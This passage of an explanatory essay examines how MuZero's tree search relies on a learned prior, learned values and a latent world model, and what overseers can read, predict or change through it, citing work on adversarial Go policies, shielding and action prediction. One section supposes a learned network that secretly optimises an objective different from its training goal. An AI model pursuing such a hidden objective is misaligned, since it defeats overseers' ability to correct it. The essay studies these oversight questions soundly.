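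Without a prior, the search in CartPole worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search in the real game. In Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, it failed completely. When He and colleagues restored the prior, the search in CartPole and Lunar Lander beat the prior alone, given enough simulations, but the improvement was small compared with the improvement from searching in the real game. In *Breakout*, the search never beat the prior alone.

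These tests are harder than MuZero's normal search, because the model predicts random moves worst and 128 steps is nearly 13 times as far as the Lunar Lander model unrolls in training. In ordinary play, with the learned value in place, all three groups of agents scored substantially higher with search than without it. The *Breakout* result may also be due to search without guidance being too weak for that game, however good the model is, since removing the prior lowered the score no more with the learned model than with the real game.

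He and colleagues found more direct evidence that the prior protects the search from model errors. In CartPole, after 2,000 steps of training, they measured the model's prediction errors along the paths that the search followed. The errors were smaller when the prior guided the search than when every action had the same prior probability. The prior saves time in both AlphaZero and MuZero by directing the search to promising moves, and in MuZero it also keeps the search on actions covered by the model's training data.

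Errors in the learned values can also mislead a search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignores the prior, passes the highest value it finds back up the tree instead of an average, and plays the action with the highest value. Any amount of it made play collapse, even when the real simulator replaced the dynamics function. The simulator's transitions are exact, so the errors in that case had to come from the learned values.

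Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has five actions, so after five simulations the search has looked one step ahead at each of them and plays the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the prior. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that values are less reliable after improbable actions, because training rarely reaches the states that follow. But their search differs from MuZero's in several ways, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping the prior from the effect of always taking the highest value.

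### How strongly the prior holds the search back

The mathematics of the selection rule shows how this protection works and when it wears off. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, analysed the rule that AlphaZero and MuZero share. They showed that the share of visits each action receives approaches the distribution *y* that maximises

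Σ *q*(*a*) · *y*(*a*) − *λ* · KL(*P*, *y*)

Here *q*(*a*) is the search's average value for action *a*, and *P* is the policy prior. The first term is higher when more visits go to actions with high values. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior. KL(*P*, *y*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ *P*(*a*) · log(*P*(*a*)/*y*(*a*)). It is zero when *y* matches the prior and grows as the two move apart. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation, so MCTS amounts to regularised policy optimisation. The weight of the penalty is

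*λ* = *c* · √*N* / (|*A*| + *N*)

where *N* is the number of simulations, |*A*| the number of actions and *c* the constant from the selection rule. Since *N* grows faster than its square root, *λ* shrinks as the search gets longer, roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. The distribution that solves the problem is

*y*(*a*) = *λ* · *P*(*a*) / (*α* − *q*(*a*))

with *α* set so that the shares add up to 1.

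Take the earlier node where action A has an average value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.9, and action B has an average value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.1. If the averages stay the same and *c* is 1.25, the formula gives these shares:

| Simulations | *λ* | Visits to A | Visits to B | Lead in value that B needs for half the visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 81% | 19% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 64% | 36% | 0.14 |
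| 800 | 0.04 | 37% | 63% | 0.07 |

The last column comes from setting both shares to one half, which gives a required lead of 2*λ* · (*P*(A) − *P*(B)). B's actual lead is 0.10, so it gets more visits than A in the 800-simulation search but not in the shorter ones.

Suppose B's lead is an error in the model, and B is really worth 0.50, the same as A, or less. The search of 50 simulations still favours A, as the prior does, so the error has little effect. The search of 800 simulations favours B because of the error. If B's lead is real, however, the longer search is right and the shorter one misses a better move. The formula gives the same result in both cases because the model's value estimates are the same.

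Grill and colleagues used their result to build a variant of AlphaZero that replaces the visit counts with the exact solution *y*. It reliably outperformed the original in several domains. One advantage is that *y* changes as soon as a short search finds a very good position, while the visit counts may need many more simulations to reflect it. An overseer could also compute *y* from a saved tree, since the code stores every number in the formula, and compare it with the prior to see how far the values had moved the choice.

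### What happens in longer searches

The fading penalty suggests that longer searches should help where the model and values are accurate and may hurt where they are not. The clearest benefit was in Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move and then allowed up to 10 seconds. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero throughout, although AlphaZero searched with the exact rules. On Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and even longer searches slightly lowered the average score. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the Atari models are less accurate.

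Guei and colleagues varied the search length for their five small MuZero agents. Hamrick and colleagues did the same in seven tasks, with up to 625 simulations. Four of the tasks were games, namely Sokoban, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, and the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated body and had to swing up and balance a double pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) or stand up (Humanoid).

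| Task | Tested by | Simulations in training | Effect of longer searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, full board | Schrittwieser and colleagues | 800 | Stronger play, even with searches about 100 times longer |
| Go on 9 × 9, Gomoku | Guei and colleagues | 16 | Stronger play |
| Acrobot, Sokoban | Hamrick and colleagues | 50 and 25 | Slightly better |
| *Pong* | Guei and colleagues | 18 | No change |
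| *Hero*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, Cheetah, Humanoid | Hamrick and colleagues | 50 | No clear effect |
| *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* | Guei and colleagues | 18 | Worse after thousands of simulations |
| Minipacman | Hamrick and colleagues | 10 | Worse |

Results improve in the board games and worsen in some of the maze and arcade games, which fits the idea that model errors limit the search. The strongest support comes from replacing the learned model with the real simulator. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, 625 simulations in the learned model made no clear difference, but the same number in the simulator more than doubled the score. Part of that gain came from information no model could have had, since the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible and the few screen images that MuZero receives don't show it. Across all seven tasks, the simulator raised the median score by only about two percentage points.

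Hamrick and colleagues also tested Minipacman agents in mazes they had never seen. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, scores rose further and began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Exact transitions only postponed the decline, again because the search depended on learned values and a learned prior that didn't fit the new mazes.

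### Whether the errors cancel out

MuZero plays very well even though its model's predictions get worse with every step. Guei and colleagues tried to explain why, starting with the branches of the search tree that continue after the game has ended. In Gomoku, these branches make up more of the tree as the game nears its end and as the number of simulations increases, because the search runs out of legal moves to try. They unrolled the model for 100 steps past the end of each of 500 games and found that the predicted values stayed close to the real result for about ten steps. Branches that continue only a little past the end therefore barely distort the average values used in the search.

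Their main explanation is that errors cancel out when the search averages many values. They tested this on runs of *N* consecutive positions by comparing the network's average value for the encoded positions with its average value for the same positions as predicted by the dynamics function. In Go and Gomoku, a run of 15 positions matches the average depth of the search tree after 400 simulations, and a run of 30 matches its average depth after more than 10,000.

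In Go, the error in a single value grew as the model was unrolled further, but the error in the average value was much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Gomoku showed a similar trend, and its errors levelled off at around 0.2. In *Pong*, averaging made no significant difference to the error, and Guei and colleagues conclude that the predicted values were consistently too high or consistently too low, by a limited amount.

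They turn this finding into a more general argument. Write each value found below an action as *μ* + *δ*, where *μ* is the true expected value and *δ* the error. The average of *n* such values is then

*μ* + (*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₙ) / *n*

If the second part shrinks to zero as the search continues, the usual proof for MCTS applies and the search eventually settles on the best action. The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the errors cancelling. Errors of +0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.2 average to zero, but if every error is +0.1, the average stays at +0.1 however many there are.

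Guei and colleagues assume, based on their measurements, that the errors cancel, but in *Pong* they don't. Performance in *Pong* still holds up because the game is easy, and perhaps also because a constant error need not matter. If every action looks 0.1 better than it is, the best action still ranks first. Errors that don't cancel do harm when they are larger for some actions than for others, and He and colleagues found larger errors for actions the agent rarely takes.

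The measurements also cover only part of the search. Guei and colleagues could encode only real positions, so their averages include only moves that were actually played, and most moves in a search tree never are. All the values below an unplayed move derive from the same predicted latent state, so if that state is wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction. More simulations below the move would then make its average value steadier without making it more accurate.

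Even errors that cancel on average lead to overestimates when a program picks the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.50 and each estimate is off by 0.10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. At least one estimate will be too high in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the highest is almost always 0.60. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. MuZero is less exposed to it than the breadth-first search, because it averages estimates and because searching an overestimated move again can bring its average down. But it also favours moves with high estimates at every node further down, so its averages still tend to be too high.

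The averaging test did not include *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, the two games in which long searches made play worse. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search in these games. Measuring whether the errors cancel in both games would test this explanation.

### Searches that keep track of uncertainty

A search could treat uncertain predictions differently if it had an estimate of their uncertainty. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that a long search settles on the best plan in the learned model, which may be a poor plan in the real environment. Where the model is inaccurate, they warn, the search may lead to "arbitrarily bad actions". Their method stores an uncertainty estimate alongside each value in the tree. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data,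 unlike the uncertainty of a die roll, which more data cannot remove.

The method first estimates how unfamiliar each state and action is. In a small environment it can count how often the agent has been there. In a large one it can use a network that makes bigger errors on inputs unlike those in its training data. This gives a variance for each predicted reward and for the value of the leaf, and the search adds them up along the path:

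Var(*G*) = Var(*r*₁) + *γ*² · Var(*r*₂) + … + *γ*²ˡ · Var(*v*)

If three rewards have a variance of 0.01 each and the leaf value has a variance of 0.06, the total variance is 0.09 when we ignore the discount, so the standard deviation is 0.3. An action with an average value of 0.6 from such a path could easily be worth 0.3 or 0.9.

The sum assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful when each predicted state is computed from the one before. Across simulations, however, Oren and colleagues more cautiously average the standard deviations of all the paths below an action, so ten paths with a standard deviation of 0.3 still give 0.3. Assuming that the ten errors were independent would have given 0.09. A longer search therefore doesn't lower the uncertainty merely by being longer, which avoids the weak point in Guei and colleagues' argument.

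When selecting an action, the search replaces the average value *q* with *q* + *βσ*, where *σ* is the averaged standard deviation and *β* sets its weight. Oren and colleagues use a *β* of zero or more, and any positive value steers the search towards uncertain actions. This helps in training, when the agent needs to discover where the rewards are. Combined with AlphaZero, the method learned a programming task in the assembly language Subleq in far fewer attempts. It also solved versions of Deep Sea, a benchmark with a hard-to-find reward, that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve.

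A deployed agent would more likely need a negative *β*, which would make the search avoid actions whose consequences the model has no data on. Oren and colleagues mention this kind of pessimism as a common way to reduce overestimation, but their aim was to improve exploration. An overseer could also leave *β* at zero and print *σ* next to each branch to indicate which predictions rest on experience. Before relying on that, someone would need to check that *σ* is large where predictions are wrong, for instance by repeating He and colleagues' test on unlikely actions.

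In MuZero, an estimate computed only from latent states would also miss any distinctions those states omit. If the delivery robot has merged its two corridors, the merged state would count as familiar, and *σ* would be low, even if the robot had met a person only once.

### How much of the choice the search makes

Even if the model's predictions are accurate, the search tree may not explain why the agent chose a move. If the prior had already determined the choice, the agent would have made the same move with a different tree or with none. Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes at each stage by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some purposes.

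The table gives the scores of three versions of MuZero that used search only during training. One used it to produce the policy targets, one to choose the moves played, and one for both. After training, all three acted from the prior alone. The scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for choosing training moves only | Search for both |
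|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Go on 9 × 9 | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| *Hero* | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A version that looked only one step ahead in training and acted from the prior had a median score of 47. Using search for both purposes in training raised the median to 90, and also using it when acting added the last 10 points. In most of these tasks, search therefore contributed more to the score during training than when the agent chose the moves that an overseer would want explained.

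The search doesn't have to be deep to be useful in training. Hamrick and colleagues limited the trees used in training to two steps and still got reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn *Ms. Pac-Man* with only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of possible actions, although it learned faster with more.

Go and Acrobot are the exceptions. When the Go agent acted without search, its share of wins against Pachi, which plays at a strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' tests, search improved on the raw policy throughout training in both Go and *Ms. Pac-Man*, but by much more in Go. A search tree from a Go agent is therefore more likely to contain the reason for a move than one from most of the other agents in the table.

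Scores only indirectly measure how often the search changes an agent's move. An agent could score 93 without search because the search almost never changes its move, or because it often switches between moves that are about equally good. A single critical move could also depend on the search even if most moves in the game don't. Comparing the prior with the visit counts is more direct, because it shows whether the prior and the search rank the same move highest at each decision.

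If the two agree, the formula from Grill and colleagues shows how much the values could have mattered. In a search of 50 simulations over two actions with priors of 0.98 and 0.02, the less likely action would need a value lead of 0.33 to get half the visits. On Atari, where MuZero rescales values to run from 0 to 1, that is a third of the distance between the lowest and highest values in the whole tree. Almost any set of predictions would therefore have led to the same move. The line that the program prints may be an accurate forecast, but the agent chose the move because of the training that produced the prior, including thousands of earlier searches from other situations. A developer could save those searches, but no single one would explain the move.

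If the search chooses a different move from the one the prior preferred, its predictions are part of the reason. These predictions most need checking, because the agent has moved away from the actions it has the most experience with. In Go, the results of long searches suggest that such a change is usually an improvement. In *Breakout* or *Ms. Pac-Man*, after thousands of simulations, it may well be a mistake. An overseer with a simulator can play out both moves to check whether the predicted advantage is real. Without a simulator, the overseer has only the model's own estimate of that advantage.

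## The learned rewards and values that the search pursues

MuZero's search looks for actions with a high sum of predicted rewards plus a predicted value for the last state on the path. Trained networks supply both predictions, and the real rewards enter only during training, as targets for those networks. A programmer can change a chess engine's goal by rewriting the code that decides who has won, but MuZero's search has no such code.

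AlphaZero is an intermediate case. When its search reaches the end of a game, it uses the result given by the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues had MuZero use a predicted value even there. Reversing AlphaZero's win condition would at least change the branches that reach the end of a game, but MuZero's search has no win condition that a programmer could reverse.

### How much of the goal is in the leaf value

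In board games, MuZero's search evaluates a line of play using only the leaf value. In Atari games it also counts the rewards along the path, but these often contribute much less than the leaf value, because a search looks a few steps ahead and the value covers hundreds. If a game gives one point per step forever, the total with MuZero's discount of 0.997 is 1 / (1 − 0.997), or about 333. The first five steps contribute 4.97 of that, or 1.5%, and the first 50 steps contribute 14%, so even a search 50 steps deep would rely on the leaf value for the other 86%.

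The leaf value can therefore outweigh all the rewards that the search predicts along the way. For example, path A might earn a point at each of five steps and end in a state with a predicted value of 20, while path B earns nothing over five steps and ends in a state with a predicted value of 30.

A: 4.97 + 0.997⁵ × 20 = 4.97 + 19.70 = 24.67

B: 0 + 0.997⁵ × 30 = 29.55

The search favours B, although only A has predicted rewards. If B's last state is really worth 20 as well, the agent loses five points by choosing B. An overestimate of slightly more than 5 is enough to cause this mistake.

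An overseer who prints path B sees five zeros and then 30. The printout doesn't show which events the 30 stands for. It could represent thirty small rewards or one large bonus, so the overseer can't tell what the agent is heading for.

### What replacing the goal would take

If the overseer now wants the agent to score as few points as possible, as in antichess, one line of code can multiply every predicted reward by −1. The table shows the effect on the two paths.

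| Goal in the search | Path A | Path B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points | 24.67 | 29.55 | B |
| Fewer points, with only the rewards reversed | −4.97 + 19.70 = 14.73 | 29.55 | B |
| Fewer points, with rewards and values reversed | −24.67 | −29.55 | A |

If only the rewards are reversed, the search still picks the path that leads to the most points, because the leaf values still reflect the original goal.

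Reversing the values as well gives the right answer here, but not in general. The 30 estimates what the agent would score if it kept playing for points. An agent trying to avoid points might be able to stand still at the end of path B and score nothing, which would make B the better path. To learn this, the value function needs training on play by an agent with the new goal.

The policy prior learned to match searches for the old goal, so it can override correct new values in a short search. A programmer could give every action the same prior, but experiments by He and colleagues suggest that this would make the search much worse.

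Few goals that people care about are simple reversals. The owner of the delivery robot might want to add a penalty of 5 for passing close to a person. The search would then need a function that takes a latent state and returns the penalty. Nobody can write that function by hand, because the latent state is thousands of unlabelled numbers. A developer would have to train a probe on labelled examples and use its output as a reward. This fails if the latent state no longer contains information about the person, or if the search favors states for which the probe's output is wrong.

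With the old value function, the penalty also affects the robot's choice only if the search tree reaches it. Suppose the robot passes the person on its second move. A search that stops after one move gives both corridors 9.94, as before. A search that goes one move further gives the right-hand corridor 0.997 × (−5) + 0.997² × 10, or 4.96, and the robot goes left. In a larger building, the person might be 200 moves away, too far for a short search to reach, and the robot would need a retrained value function to turn away in time.

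A simpler way to change MuZero's goal, which doesn't require anyone to read a latent state, is to compute the new reward from the camera images or the simulator, where people are visible, and retrain all the networks. Stored recordings would reduce the amount of new play needed, because MuZero can rerun its search on old games, though the new behaviour may lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. Developers can change the goal of an agent that has no search in the same way, so this isn't an oversight benefit of explicit search.

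### Whether more search corrects a wrong value

Researchers disagree about what AlphaZero's search optimises. One view is that it optimises whatever the value network has learned to score highly, which could be something that merely went along with winning in the training games, such as capturing pieces. The other view is that the network stores earlier search results to save time. A longer search reaches more real endings, whose true results replace the network's estimates, so in the limit only the rule for winning matters. Supporters of this view point out that Go programs using MCTS would give up territory when ahead, to make the win safer, because the size of the win never entered the search tree.

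The argument about the limit holds for AlphaZero but not for MuZero, where a longer search only replaces one learned value with learned values from deeper in the tree.

Nobody can run the search to its limit in Go either, and the Go program KataGo shows how far a practical search can fall short of that limit. KataGo learns from games against itself and searches with the exact rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The opponent won 97% of its games against a KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), although amateurs can beat this opponent. It exploits KataGo's tendency to rate a large ring-shaped group of stones as safe when the group is about to be captured. In one game, KataGo left the group vulnerable even with 10 million visits. The project's website,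 *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo missing many chances to save the group and still predicting a win with high confidence many moves after the game was lost.

The rules in the search were exact, so the fault must be in what the network learned. One commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments, suspects these opponents delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. A low prior on the moves that would expose the danger could make this worse.

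Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the misjudged positions to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network design. They then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

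| Defence | Games won by the new opponent | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of misjudged positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level, so these searches were very long. More search did help in some cases. Another opponent beat the program produced by the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. A longer search seems to correct some errors better than others.

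After a few rounds of defensive training, KataGo rarely lost to opponents it had already met, provided it searched a little. *ResTNet* (2024) combines transformer layers with KataGo's type of network, which made the original attacker significantly less successful than its
previous average of 70.44%. This is progress against a known attack, but it doesn't show that ResTNet would resist a new one, since Tseng and colleagues' defences also stopped known attackers and then failed against a newly trained one.

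Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that only plays itself meets an opponent with the same misjudgements, so nothing in its games corrects them. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or with methods that keep a population of different players. MuZero also learns board games from self-play, so it may well have similar errors, although Tseng and colleagues didn't test it.

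In Go, an error like this stays hidden until someone finds a way to exploit it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) starts from the point that strong play need not be perfect play, and it examines two games in which the correct answer is known. Mathematicians have solved Connect Four, and the best moves in Chomp, a game about eating squares from a chocolate bar, follow a known mathematical structure. In such games, a researcher can check the learned values directly instead of waiting for an opponent to expose errors.

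KataGo had an explicit, correct goal, but its search steered into lost positions because the value estimates at the leaves of the search tree rated them as wins. An overseer who changes a search's goal also needs learned values that are accurate for the new goal, or a search deep enough not to need them.

### Keeping the world model and replacing the rest

If the old values and prior get in the way of a new goal, a developer could discard them and keep only the model of the world. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that this could be enough to get an AI system to pursue what people intend. Ruthenis imagines tools that let people read and edit everything a system knows about the world, while its plans and values stay unreadable. People would find the concept they care about, such as following instructions as they were meant, and then train a new policy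 to pursue it or write a general search procedure over the model by hand.

Ruthenis has two reasons for expecting advanced world models to be readable. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the most efficient ways to summarise the world depend mostly on the world itself, so different learners should arrive at similar concepts. And if many parts of a system draw on one world model, that model has to store its contents in a consistent format, which people might decode all at once. Ruthenis admits that the evidence from current systems is mixed. After researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it used the new fact when asked about the tower but not when asked about Rome.

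MuZero already has the layout of Ruthenis's last option, a hand-written search over a learned model. Ruthenis supposes that the search procedure is probably fairly simple. MuZero's search is fairly simple, but it relies on a learned prior and learned values to work well. A new goal would require a new prior and new values, and training them would bring back some of the learning that the proposal was meant to avoid.

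The model may also lack the concept that the new goal requires. Ruthenis cites a theorem that a system needs to keep only the information that affects its best action, and gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores planes in the sky. Someone who later wanted to give the car's model a goal involving planes would find no concept of planes in it. A commenter on the post concluded that what a model leaves out depends on how it was trained, so people can't wait until training is over to look for good goals. Ruthenis agreed that a system learns only the concepts it has a use for.

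Ruthenis's argument about breadth is the best answer to this. A system that plays chess and separately argues with people can keep two unconnected models. But if it can argue with its opponent during the game, the opponent's moves are evidence of how they think, and the argument may distract the opponent from the board. The more varied a system's tasks are, the less its model can leave out. This makes the proposal more plausible for a general system than for a MuZero trained on a single video game.

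Another commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis didn't dispute this, since knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips. The proposal is to use the readable model to build a second agent that has the intended purpose.

### Whether an agent would pursue the concept it was given

Jacob Cannell, another writer on alignment, has described a way to build such an agent for the video game *Minecraft*. The developer trains a MuZero-like agent until its world model behaves exactly like the game. The developer then finds how the model represents diamond tools, writes a short function that counts them, and trains the full agent with this count in place of the usual score. The resulting program combines a learned world model, a planner, and a hand-written goal. Cannell argues that learning can't corrupt the goal because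 no part of it is learned.

A critic of this proposal doubted that anyone knows how to make a system robustly pursue a concept, even after finding the concept. Changing an agent's training signal will change its behaviour, but that isn't the same as writing a goal into it. The critic worried mainly that as agents became much more capable, they would find new kinds of plans whose outcomes the old concept of a diamond might misclassify. A strong search would then exploit those errors.

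Cannell replied that in the example the model is a perfect copy of the game, so the count is correct for any plan. An agent that moves to a new domain would need to go through the same steps again. In the real world, the model, the planning and the goal would all be imperfect. But people manage to pursue goals with imperfect models, so Cannell expects errors in the model and the planning to make the agent worse at its goal without directing it towards a different one.

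KataGo partly supports Cannell, since its misjudgements made it lose games but did not give it an aim other than winning. The Atari example supports the critic, because the leftover values directed the search towards the old goal. The effect of learned values depends on where they came from. Cannell treats them as an optional way to save time. If the planner could count the tools at the end of every complete plan, its goal would be the written function. But for any task that takes thousands of steps, the planner would need learned values, and those would determine most of its choices.

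The *Minecraft* example also assumes an exact copy of the game, which MuZero's loss doesn't require. A developer following Cannell's steps would need to add another loss, such as one for predicting the whole screen.

### Learned parts that might optimise for something else

Treating the parts as separable also assumes that the learned parts only make predictions. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which they called a mesa-optimiser. Its objective could differ from the one its designers used in training, and replacing the written goal would not change that objective.

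One participant in discussions of this idea estimated that AlphaZero's policy network still plays chess at about the level of an International Master without the tree search. The same participant suspected that the network already does some searching internally, and that it would have to do more to match the full program.

A sceptic's most direct reply is that stored rules of thumb can produce any level of play, given a large enough network. A bigger network might even search less, because it could store more. Someone offered a counterexample in which two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and a computer scrambles the string with a cryptographic function after each turn. After ten turns, the first binary digit of the result decides the winner. The 1,024 ways to play have no usable pattern, so the only general method is to try them out. The sceptic accepted the example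 but limited the claim to realistic tasks, and admitted having no definition of a realistic task.

The sceptic also doubted that a capable learned system would divide neatly into an objective and the abilities that serve it. People don't seem to have a single fixed objective either, and sometimes change their minds about what they want from life. A system without a clear objective might be safer or more dangerous than one that has one, but it would be harder to give a new goal because there would be no single place to put it.

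In MuZero, a network of this kind could influence the agent's choice only through the predicted rewards, values, policies and next latent states that it passes to the search code. That influence could still be large, because the search uses them to choose the move. An overseer can compare predicted rewards and values with what happens in the real game, and consistent errors in one direction would deserve investigation. Such errors wouldn't prove that the network was pursuing something, because KataGo's errors were also consistent, and Tseng and colleagues could explain them as a gap in what it had learned from self-play.

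## What an overseer can predict and change by reading the search

The line of moves a chess engine prints is also a forecast of what it will play. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how useful such a forecast is for a trained MuZero, and compared it with what an overseer can learn from the internal activations of agents that have no search written into their code.

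### Predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues' agents played Sokoban on levels with four boxes and four targets. Each level can be solved in several ways, but the player can only push boxes, not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. At each step, the researchers tried to predict the agent's next five actions. They also painted a random empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue tile has no effect on the game. It represents something an overseer cares about but the reward doesn't depend on. Their real-world example of an event an overseer might want to predict is a self-driving car running a red light.

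For each of four agent types, a separate neural network, the predictor, received the current level, the action the agent had just chosen and some of the agent's internal computation.

| Agent | How it chooses an action | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Written tree search in a learned model | The most visited line, with its predicted states, actions and rewards |
| Thinker | Learned use of a learned model | Every line it tried, and a summary of the tree |
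| DRC | Recurrent network with no written search, which appears to plan internally | Hidden activations at every internal step |
| IMPALA | Network with no search and no sign of planning | Activations of the last convolutional layer |

Thinker gets extra actions that try out moves in its model, and it learns when to use them.

The predictors learned from up to 50,000 recorded moves by the fully trained agents. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% with it. If all five actions were equally hard to predict and the errors were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

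MuZero runs a new search after every move, so it can abandon the line it just printed. The predictor could also learn when plans tend to change, so the 87% isn't the rate at which MuZero followed its plan. A person who expects MuZero to follow the printed line might do worse than the predictor.

Plans also made it much easier to predict whether MuZero and Thinker would stand on the blue tile. For DRC and IMPALA, the hidden activations didn't help. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignore the tile because it doesn't affect the reward. When the predictor also received IMPALA's earlier layers, its event predictions improved slightly, probably because those layers still encoded the tile.

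An ordinary MuZero might well have dropped the tile too. Chung and colleagues gave theirs the world model from Thinker, which predicts the visible state of the level, and added a loss for the difference between the predicted and the real picture so that the model would keep features irrelevant to the reward. The plans were therefore readable by design. MuZero also solved more levels with these changes than with its original architecture, which Chung and colleagues attribute to the extra training signal from predicting what the level looks like.

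In an ordinary MuZero, an overseer could still read the actions in the most visited line, but the states along it would be latent. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 87% would remain without the pictures, because the predictor always received them together with the actions. With a copy of the level, an overseer could replay the five actions to see whether they cross the blue tile.

### Simulating the agent instead

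Chung and colleagues also tested a way to predict agents that have no plan to read. They trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, but these agents never used it to choose their actions. The trained agents then played five steps inside this model, and the predictor received a recording. These predictions of both actions and events were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The model was so accurate that the agents behaved in it almost as they did in the real game.

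So in Sokoban, accurate prediction didn't require a written search. But the simulation needs a model that can predict the agent's inputs, which would be hard if they were camera images from a real car. Chung and colleagues didn't simulate MuZero and Thinker, because both agents would have to plan five steps ahead at each of the five simulated steps, which requires a model that works for ten steps. They therefore compared predictions of different agents rather than two ways of predicting the same agent.

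Chung and colleagues then made accurate models harder to learn in three separate tests. They used a much smaller model in one. In another, the game replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which their deterministic model couldn't represent. In the third, the screen showed the character up to one step away from its real position. Predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than on simulation. They explain that a search can still find a good plan with badly predicted states, as long as the rewards and values are about right, but a simulated agent has to react to those states, which may be unlike any it met in training.

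For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better. In one example from the small model, a box went through a wall and the blue tile had vanished from the picture. This shows an advantage of readable states, because anyone who knows Sokoban can see that the model is wrong. These tests used only one agent of each type per condition, compared with three in the main experiment, and all the agents played badly in the third condition.

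The evidence comes from one game and a horizon of five steps. The agents always took their most probable action, without deliberate randomness, and the event was harmless and common enough to learn from examples. A rare event is harder to warn about. Suppose that a dangerous event follows one situation in 1,000, and that a predictor catches 90% of these cases but raises an alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 situations it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Chung and colleagues note that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that was not about to do anything wrong.

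### Forbidding an action

An overseer who sees a bad action coming can easily rule it out at the root of the search tree. MuZero's code already removes illegal moves there, and a programmer can make it remove any other action too. The agent then can't take that action, however wrong its model is. Chung and colleagues list this technique, called shielding, among existing methods for keeping agents safe.

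A ban at the root doesn't stop the search from planning to use the action later. Suppose the delivery robot may no longer open fire doors. It can go to the loading bay, which is worth 9 if it continues through a fire door and 3 if it doesn't, or it can take the main corridor, which is worth 6. With a ban only at the root, the search assigns the loading bay a value of 9, so the robot goes there. When it arrives, the ban stops it from opening the fire door, and it gets 3.

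To avoid this, the programmer can apply the ban at every node. This is also easy in MuZero, because each branch carries the name of its action even though the states are unreadable. But the ban doesn't correct the learned values. If the robot could open fire doors during training, a line that ends just before the door still gets a value of about 9. Fixing this requires either extending the search past the door or retraining the value function with the ban in place.

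Most bans that people care about depend on the situation. Driving forward, for example, is harmless in an empty corridor but dangerous when someone is in the way. A chess programmer can check whether a ban applies to a position with a few lines of code, but in MuZero a trained network has to check this from the latent state.

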